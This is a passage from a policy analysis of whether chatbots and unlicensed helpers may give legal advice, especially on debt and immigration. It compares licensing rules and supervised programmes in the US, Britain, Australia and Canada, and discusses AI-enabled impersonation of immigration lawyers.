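Some of Upsolve's arguments would be weaker if a chatbot developer made them. Upsolve's volunteers have speech rights of their own, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is anybody's speech. In the Florida case against Character.AI, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer might do better to argue that users have a right to receive the information.

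The volunteers also would not draft pleadings or file anything. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects this work. General assistants do a lot of drafting, so even if Upsolve wins its appeal, the ruling might cover a chatbot that explains which box to tick but not one that writes a motion.

Upsolve's safeguards are also hard to match in a general assistant. Its volunteers had to stay within a guide that outside experts had reviewed, and promise to follow the professional rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A chatbot built only for the debt form could come close to this, but ChatGPT could not, because it will also discuss the user's divorce and immigration status in the same conversation.

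Kaplan stressed that New York restricts legal advice without prohibiting it, because anyone can qualify for a licence. He also mentioned an exemption for people who complete two semesters of law school and work in an approved programme under a lawyer. A chatbot developer could argue, as Upsolve could not, that the restriction is close to a complete prohibition for software, which cannot go to law school or pass a character check. New York could reply that the developer is free to hire lawyers to approve the advice, though that would be impossible at the scale of ChatGPT.

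Under Kaplan's approach, better accuracy would not solve the problem, even if a developer's chatbot ticked the right box every time. He called Upsolve's promise of reliable advice "beside the point", because a court has to consider everyone who might give such advice, not just the people who sued. Legislators don't have to reason this way, and a record of good results should matter a great deal to them.

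At the 2024 hearing, the state's lawyer said nonlawyers may hand out a pamphlet but may not apply "their own legal knowledge, judgment, skill [and] expertise" to a case, according to Law360's *Non-Atty Advice To Debtors Is Unprotected, 2nd Circ. Told*. OpenAI says ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill. If a court accepted that, it might treat a chatbot like a pamphlet and allow it, but this seems unlikely when the user gets the same personal answer a volunteer would have given.

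### Supervised trials in South Carolina, Utah and Arizona

South Carolina shows how a programme like Upsolve's can get permission. The state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wanted to train volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. It first sued in federal court on free-speech grounds. The judge left the question of state law to the state courts, so the NAACP asked the state's Supreme Court to approve the programme and dropped the free-speech claim.

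In 2024 the court agreed provisionally, for three years. Hickey says the volunteers take four training modules and pass tests, lawyers periodically review each volunteer's work, and the NAACP shares data on what goes well and badly. Hickey suggests that other groups could reduce their legal risk by copying this supervision and asking for approval first.

A legal aid group could run a chatbot on much the same terms. It could limit the chatbot to questions about eviction, test it on realistic cases before launch and have a lawyer read a random sample of chats each week. The chatbot's work would be easier to check than volunteers' work because the software keeps a complete record, but tenants would have to agree to let someone read it.

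Utah went further in 2020, when its Supreme Court opened a supervised trial, often called a sandbox, in which approved companies can offer legal services that the usual rules forbid, including help from nonlawyers and software. The companies report complaints that a customer got a bad legal result, failed to use a right because of ignorance or bad advice, or bought a service they did not need.

Since 2021 Arizona has licensed law firms that nonlawyers own or help to run. A technology company can therefore own a law firm and invest in its software, but the firm still needs lawyers for the legal work. The licensing scheme doesn't authorise a general-purpose chatbot to advise the public without them.

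Berry and Greenberg write that there is little evidence that letting nonlawyers provide limited legal services has harmed consumers. Their brief cites a June 2025 Stanford report covering five years of data on such reforms. This is encouraging, but complaints are a poor way to detect bad advice. A debtor who is told to tick the wrong box and loses may never find out that another box would have won the case. Regulators would learn more if a lawyer checked a random sample of the advice, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

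### Who wants what, and the replies

**Restrict.** New York's attorney general defends the licensing law against Upsolve, and the sponsors of Senate Bill 7263 want to extend its principle to chatbots. According to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*, legal aid organisations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups supported the state in the first appeal. These supporters can't easily be accused of protecting lawyers' fees. Their best argument is that people being sued can't judge the advice they get, and that a court may not let them undo a mistake, such as a wrong tick on a form that gives away a good defence.

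Upsolve's supporters reply that most debtors now file nothing and lose. The NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice took Upsolve's side, so groups that work for poor people disagree about this too. The dispute is about whether unlicensed help is better than none, which an experiment could test better than a legal brief. The answer may differ between debtors who would otherwise default and those who would have found a legal aid lawyer.

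**License or supervise.** The courts in South Carolina and Utah have chosen this route, and Hickey favours something like it for nonprofits. It lets a state find out how well a service works before allowing it everywhere, and withdraw permission if it works badly. But it suits services with a defined task. A state would struggle to approve every legal answer ChatGPT might give, and the model could change a month after approval. People will also keep using unapproved assistants, which are free and already on their phones. Small charities could find approval hardest to afford, since they have less money for compliance than OpenAI.

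**Allow, with liability for harm.** Berry and Greenberg want New York to rely on ordinary claims for fraud, negligence and breach of duty. Good advice would then be legal no matter who gave it, and the state would not have to define the practice of law. *Chiles* offers some support. According to its official summary, malpractice claims leave more room for speech because the client has to prove an injury.

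This works only if injured people can sue. Someone who lost a home because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline would have to find a lawyer, prove that the right deadline would have saved the home and overcome the company's terms of use. A court might also rule that the company owed no duty of care, or that the law does not compensate purely financial losses. A state that chose this option would need to create a clear right to sue, which the New York Senate has just removed from its bill.

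States could allow chatbots to give legal help as long as they carry a disclosure, as Texas already does with legal software. Berry and Greenberg also suggest disclaimers, which Upsolve gives its clients. Disclosure costs little and leaves the choice to the user. It also raises fewer free-speech problems than a ban, because courts are more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts.

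Labelling advice as AI-written may not make people more careful. In the British experiment, readers who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice were no less willing to act on it than those who didn't. A label would probably do less than a warning about the specific answer, such as "This assumes you last paid in 2012. Check the date on your bank statement before you tick the box."

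## Who may give immigration advice: Britain, Australia and the United States

English law reserves a few tasks for lawyers, such as conducting a lawsuit, and lets anyone give most other legal advice. A volunteer in England, unlike one in New York, may tell a debtor which box to tick on a court form. Immigration advice is an exception. Under the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999, which applies throughout the United Kingdom, a business or charity commits a crime if it tells people which visa to apply for without being registered or exempt. The offence can lead to prison, according to Legal Futures' *New powers for regulator to crack down on immigration advisers*.

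Australia and Canada have similar laws, and the US government limits who may represent people before its immigration agencies. All these rules are aimed at human advisers, and only Australia's regulator seems to have said much about AI.

### Why immigration advice needs a licence

People applying for asylum or a visa may speak little English and know nothing about the system. A mistake can separate a family, and someone deported because of bad advice will find it hard to sue the adviser from abroad. Many applicants are also afraid to complain to a government that could remove them.

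Governments also regulate advisers to stop them from coaching clients to cheat. *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act* (2025), a factsheet from Britain's regulator, the Immigration Advice Authority, says the Authority will be able to suspend an adviser at once if there is an immediate risk "to clients or the immigration system".

Britain doesn't require immigration advisers to be lawyers. In early 2025 the Immigration Advice Authority regulated more than 3,700 advisers, according to Legal Futures' *There aren’t enough immigration advisers, says rebranded regulator*. Advisers take a written test and register at one of three levels, which range from basic applications to appeals.

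### What an unregistered helper may do

*Immigration Assistance*, a July 2025 practice note from the Immigration Advice Authority, explains how much an unregistered person can do. A helper must be registered to give advice, which means offering an opinion on what someone should do, or on their options, based on what that person has said. Acting for someone, for example by making an application to the Home Office, is an "immigration service" and also requires registration.

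The first two columns of the table come from the note. The last column gives the equivalent for a chatbot, which the note does not cover.

| What the helper does | Must the helper register? | The same help from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hands out a general booklet | No | Explaining how a visa route works |
| Points to official guidance or a registered adviser | No | Linking to the guidance or the adviser register |
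| Translates a form or a lawyer's letter | No | Translating an uploaded letter |
| Explains what a form asks and enters the person's answers | No, at least for the EU Settlement Scheme and online visa accounts | Typing the user's own answers into the form |
| Says whether someone's evidence meets the rules | Yes | Checking a draft application |
| Submits a detainee's bail application | Yes | Sending the application as an AI agent |

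In one of the note's examples, Kostadin wants to bring his partner Silvia to Britain. A librarian is allowed to help him install the app that checks identity documents. Kostadin then asks whether it will be a problem that he and Silvia have often lived apart for work. The librarian is not allowed to answer that, but can help him find a registered adviser.

A chatbot would probably just answer Kostadin's question, as chatbots often did with immigration questions in the American audit by Escher and colleagues.

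Sending Kostadin to an adviser helps only if one has time for him. In the *IAA Newsletter April 2026* (2026), Gaon Hart, the head of the Immigration Advice Authority, acknowledges that "demand outstrips supply".

Under the note, people may give occasional free advice to close friends if they explain that they are not qualified. This exemption would not cover a chatbot, because anyone who advises more widely or frequently has to register.

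### Whether the British law reaches a chatbot

The Immigration Advice Authority usually pursues people such as Syed Ali Shah Gilani, who pleaded guilty to three counts of giving immigration advice and services while unqualified. In January 2026 a court gave him a 14-month suspended prison sentence and ordered £11,000 in compensation for victims, according to the Authority's *IAA Newsletter January 2026* (2026).

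The company behind a general assistant would be much harder to prosecute. The official guidance *How to become a regulated immigration adviser* explains that immigration advice must concern a particular individual and come from "a person who knows that he is giving such advice". ChatGPT is not a person, and normally nobody at OpenAI knows that Kostadin is asking about Silvia. OpenAI must know that many people ask ChatGPT about visas, but that may not be enough, because the law refers to advice about one individual. Nippon has a similar difficulty in its suit against OpenAI.

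The Act also covers only advice given in the United Kingdom. The practice note describes Wang Shu, a student in Belfast who finds a Dublin advice firm online. The firm can advise her online without registering in Britain, but its representative would commit a crime by meeting her in Northern Ireland to give the same advice. If a chatbot's answer counts as coming from wherever the company that runs it is based, most general assistants are outside the Act for the same reason.

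As a result, a London start-up that built a careful visa chatbot might risk prosecution, while a company in California could offer a careless one to the same users. Making the chatbot free would not protect the start-up, because the Act applies to businesses "whether or not for profit".

The law may apply more easily to an AI agent that writes to the Home Office on a user's behalf. Writing on the user's behalf would be an immigration service, and the guidance defines such a service without mentioning what the provider knows. A prosecutor would still have to show that a person had provided the service in Britain.

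The Immigration Advice Authority does not seem to have taken a public position on chatbots. Its practice note does not mention AI, and its *IAA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) mentions AI only in the title of a training video for advisers, "AI in the Tribunal".

### The £15,000 fines

The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 will let the Authority fine registered and unregistered advisers up to £15,000. It will be able to fine an unregistered adviser without a criminal conviction if it is satisfied that the person probably committed the offence. The Authority's factsheet says it will also be able to order refunds and compensation of up to £250,000.

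The fines do not appear to be in force yet. The Act became law on 2 December 2025, but on 24 November 2026 Business Quarter's *Immigration advice watchdog consults on £15,000 penalties* (2026) described the powers as still being prepared. The Authority was consulting on how to calculate the penalties.

Once the fines start, they will make it cheaper to act against someone like Gilani, but they probably won't make it easier to act against OpenAI, because the Authority will still have to find that someone committed the existing offence, under the same definition of advice. In February 2026 ministers gained a power to change the list of immigration matters that the law covers, but that list does not set who or what can give advice.

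### Garfield and other supervised services

In May 2025 another British regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm built around AI. The firm uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts letters and court papers, and needs the client's approval before each step. The regulator said the system would not suggest case law, because of the high risk of errors, and that named solicitors would be accountable for what it produced.

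The approval covers a firm with one well-defined task, so it is not a precedent for ChatGPT. Debt recovery is also easier to automate safely than much immigration work. A claim over an unpaid invoice needs few facts, and if Garfield makes a mistake, an insurer can compensate the client, whereas compensation cannot reverse a deportation. A simple application to visit Britain or extend a stay is closer to Garfield's work than an asylum claim is.

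Solicitors can give immigration advice without registering with the Immigration Advice Authority, so a start-up could ask the Solicitors Regulation Authority to approve a similar firm for visas. Under the official guidance, paying an outside solicitor to check a chatbot's answers would not be enough, because the solicitor's professional body must regulate the work.

FairGo, a British nonprofit that helps people apply for global talent visas, uses AI more cautiously. Its bot answers routine questions and points people to guides, leaving complex cases to volunteer advisers. FairGo's director, Hleb Buziuk, a regulated adviser, says in Legal Futures' *Community interest company uses AI to support immigration work* that the AI "doesn't make decisions or give advice". This fits the practice note well, provided that the bot detects when a routine question has become a personal one, as happened within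 a few minutes in Kostadin's conversation with the librarian.

### Australia and Canada

In Australia, only registered migration agents, lawyers and a few exempt people, such as close relatives, may give "immigration assistance", which includes preparing a visa application. The agents' regulator, the Office of the Migration Agents Registration Authority (OMARA), says in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI)* that there is no exemption for information generated by AI, and that a person who provides immigration assistance in Australia "through AI" may commit an offence.

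That warning is clearer than anything the British regulator seems to have published, but it still depends on "a person" acting "in Australia", and it is unclear whether a foreign company does so when its chatbot answers someone in Sydney. The rules for registered agents are more definite. Agents remain responsible for AI errors in their advice, and they need a client's written consent before entering personal details into an AI tool.

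OMARA might also pursue ordinary users who customise chatbots to give migration advice. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported in 2024 that paying ChatGPT users had created more than ten customised versions that offered Australian migration advice. One creator had instructed a bot to act as "a professional Australian immigration lawyer".

The bots correctly identified a protection visa as an option for a Ukrainian visitor who was afraid to go home. But they were all wrong about a skilled visa. They said Tasmania could nominate someone who lived abroad and did not work in health care, although it could not, according to the state's website.

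These results are out of date as a measure of accuracy, since ChatGPT's information then ended in April 2023, but the legal problem remains. Someone who builds a migration bot chooses its subject and writes its instructions, so they would find it much harder than OpenAI to deny knowing that the bot gives migration advice. Daniel Ghezelbash, a refugee law expert, also worried that people would trust a specialised bot more than ordinary ChatGPT, even though both had the same weaknesses.

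Canada allows several groups to advise on immigration, among them lawyers and consultants who belong to the College of Immigration and Citizenship Consultants. It recently raised its penalties for everyone else. Since 28 October 2026, anyone who gives immigration advice without authorisation faces a fine of at least C$5,000 (Baxter, 2026, *Ottawa introduces new fines for bogus, unlicensed immigration and citizenship advice*). The minimum for knowingly giving false or misleading advice is C$15,000, and the maximum penalty is C$1.5 million.

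Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *New penalties for fraudulent and unauthorized immigration and citizenship representatives* (2026) says the penalties are for breaking the law on paid advice, so they probably do not cover a free chatbot. A general assistant with a monthly subscription is a harder case, because the user is paying for help with many subjects, of which immigration is only one.

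### Representatives before US immigration agencies

In the United States, state bans on unlicensed legal practice cover immigration advice, and federal rules also govern who may represent people before the immigration agencies. Lawyers may do so, and so may "accredited representatives", nonlawyers who work for nonprofits that the Justice Department has recognised. Some representatives may deal only with the Department of Homeland Security, while others may also appear in immigration court.

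US federal rules count studying someone's case and advising on it as legal practice. They make an exception for a helper who only fills in the blanks on a printed form, charges little or nothing, and does not claim to be an expert in law or immigration procedure. A chatbot that copies a user's answers into a form might fit that exception, but not if it also chose the form or suggested a ground for asylum.

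Accreditation resembles South Carolina's programme for eviction volunteers, because an organisation is responsible for what its nonlawyers do. Representatives at a recognised nonprofit could use a chatbot to write drafts and then check them. But the Justice Department accredits individual people, so the chatbot could not replace the representative.

### Notarios and AI impostors

The licensing rules are partly meant to prevent a well-known kind of fraud. In much of Latin America a *notario público* is a highly trained lawyer, but a notary public in the United States mainly witnesses signatures. Some people exploit the confusion by calling themselves notarios and charging immigrants for legal work they are not qualified to do. *AI for Good* (Pham and Garcia, 2025) says this makes unlicensed practice an especially serious problem in immigration law. A notario may take a client's money and never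 file the application, or may file an ill-advised one that puts the client in deportation proceedings.

AI now makes it easier to impersonate a real lawyer. *TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026) found 21 TikTok accounts that used the name, likeness or videos of Mohammad Saleem, an immigration lawyer. After Saleem posted a video warning people about impostors, a fake account posted an AI-generated version in which Saleem seemed to ask viewers to message a WhatsApp number that was not Saleem's.

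Another of the accounts, with more than 100,000 followers, asked a reporter to send a $300 consultation fee to a payment account in the name of Terry Bradshaw, a famous former American football player. TikTok deactivated the account in September 2026, after the reporter's news organisation asked about it. Victor Hernandez, who lives in the Bronx, lost nearly $5,000 this year to someone who used AI-generated posts to impersonate a Florida lawyer.

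*Need and Greed* (Krajelis, 2026) reports that some fraudsters have even staged entire immigration hearings over Zoom. Another made business cards with the real bar number of Andrea Jacoski, a lawyer at the University of Miami, so a client who looked up the number would have found a genuine licence.

Stricter licensing would do little about these people, who already break the law and use someone else's licence to conceal it. A real licence does not guarantee good service either. Krajelis describes Alexandra Lozano, a lawyer in Washington state who promised Spanish-speaking immigrants that they could get legal status without leaving the country. Another lawyer told Krajelis that the business ran like an assembly line and minimised clients' contact with lawyers. Lozano surrendered the licence in May 2026 and faces two lawsuits from former clients.

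### A good lawyer, no help or a fraudster

Whether an immigrant is better off with a chatbot depends on where they would otherwise get help. Some people use one even though they have good advice available. *ChatGPT / Copilot and other AI tools are not appropriate sources*, a notice from the University of Oxford's staff immigration team, gives two examples. AI wrongly told one person that a certain funder was on the list for a Global Talent visa, and another that their job was on a list of shortage occupations. Two cases don't show how often AI is wrong, but these people could have asked a specialist team instead.

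Most people in US immigration courts have no lawyer. Pham and Garcia cite a 2016 study by Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer, which found that 37% of people facing deportation had one, and only 14% of those in detention. The share who obtained relief, meaning some form of permission to stay, differed greatly between people with and without lawyers.

| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
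| Detained | 49% | 23% |
| Not detained | 63% | 13% |

Lawyers very probably improve people's chances, but by less than the gap in the table. People with strong cases find it easier to get a lawyer, and lawyers can turn down hopeless cases. The right-hand column also suggests that the groups differ. Among people without lawyers, those in detention did better than those who were free, although preparing a case is much harder in detention.

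Immigration Bench tested neither lawyers nor people working alone, so there is no direct evidence on how a chatbot compares with a good lawyer or with no help. A study comparing people who use chatbots with people who have a lawyer and people who have no help would be very useful, but none seems to exist.

The usual argument that some help is better than none is also weaker in immigration than in eviction, where a tenant who does nothing usually loses. An immigrant who has no case pending may be safer doing nothing. If that person files a weak application on a chatbot's advice, the government gets their name and address and a reason to look into their status. Someone who already has a hearing date is in a position closer to the tenant's.

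There is even less evidence for comparing chatbots with fraudsters. Alex Norris, the British minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that unregulated advice is covert and that nobody formally records how many people receive it, according to EIN's *Government encourages complaints about poor or unregulated immigration advice*. We can't estimate how many people a chatbot might divert from a fraudster, or how they would have fared otherwise.

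A general assistant does not ask for $300 through Zelle or stage a fake hearing, and ChatGPT would at least cost less than a notario. But a chatbot could also refer people to a fraudster. The chatbots that recommended a penalised law firm in Doncaster relied on listings and reviews, so they might recommend an impostor with 100,000 followers and a page of glowing testimonials.

In Britain, a chatbot can take the simple precaution of linking to the Authority's free public register of advisers, which it can do without giving advice. Chatbots already tend to recommend national directories, which would help here. Developers could also test whether their models can detect scams by giving them messages from real and fake lawyers and counting how many they identify correctly.

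### Pham and Garcia's three apps

Huyen Pham, a law professor at Texas A&M University, and Bryan Garcia, a law student there, think lawyers should give immigrants AI apps to use themselves, despite these risks. They propose one app for practising immigration interviews, one that explains people's rights, and one that collects a new client's story for a lawyer. They do not want the apps to give legal advice or replace lawyers.

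People could use the apps at night through WhatsApp and in languages, such as Dari, that legal aid offices struggle to cover. The apps could also help people who are afraid to leave home. Legal aid groups used to hold workshops in churches and schools, where government policy generally restricted immigration arrests. The Trump administration revoked that policy, so attending a workshop is now riskier.

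To practise for the interview, an applicant for citizenship would upload the completed application, and the app would play a sceptical officer who asks about any inconsistencies. Lawyers may object that too much practice makes people sound rehearsed, or that dishonest applicants will use the app to work out which stories succeed. Pham and Garcia suggest limiting the number of sessions and training the app to refuse questions such as "What kind of asylum cases usually win?" Applicants could easily get round these limits by asking a general assistant to play the officer as often as they like.

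A bigger problem arises when the app finds a mistake in the application. If the app doesn't point it out, the applicant may repeat it to a real officer, but suggesting a correction is what the Florida court forbade Marilyn Brumbaugh to do with her clients' divorce papers.

A user might ask what to do if officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) come to the house. The app would explain that people generally do not have to open the door unless a judge has signed the warrant. A warrant signed only by an ICE officer does not allow officers to enter without consent. Pham and Garcia count this as legal information, but they would have the app refuse to say how the user could best win an asylum case.

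One of their examples shows how hard this limit is to keep. They say the app could advise the person named in a warrant to step outside and close the door, which would protect the rest of the household. This looks like legal advice, because it recommends what a particular person should do. It could also be bad advice, because officers who had no right to enter the house could then arrest that person on the doorstep. Whether stepping outside is wise depends on the kind of warrant, which the user may have misread.

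Pham and Garcia want lawyers to reduce errors by choosing the app's source material, keeping it up to date and testing the app with confusing questions before release. That should help with recent policy changes, where general assistants did worst in Immigration Bench, but it would take continuing work by legal aid lawyers, who are already short of time. Pham and Garcia expect an app to take less effort to update than a website, but they give no figures.

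The third app would ask a new client questions and organise the answers for a lawyer. This seems the safest of the three, because a lawyer reads the result before anyone acts on it and can ask about anything missing.

Some clients may not want to describe torture or rape to a machine. Pham and Garcia reply that AI can express empathy, and cite a study in which lay people rated ChatGPT's answers to patients as more empathetic than doctors' answers about 73% of the time. But they were rating written replies to medical questions, and the study did not test whether a frightened person would tell a chatbot more than they would tell a lawyer.

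Privacy is the more serious objection, as Pham and Garcia recognise. They warn that data brokers often buy personal information and that immigration enforcement agencies then use it. They suggest encrypting the answers and storing names and addresses in a separate file. This would protect some clients, but an asylum story can identify a person without a name, because it may include a home town, a political party and the date of an arrest.

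A legal aid group's app might have better legal protection than a general assistant. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff left open the possibility that a chatbot could count as a lawyer's agent. That description fits an app provided by a lawyer much better than it fits ChatGPT, but no court seems to have ruled on such an app.
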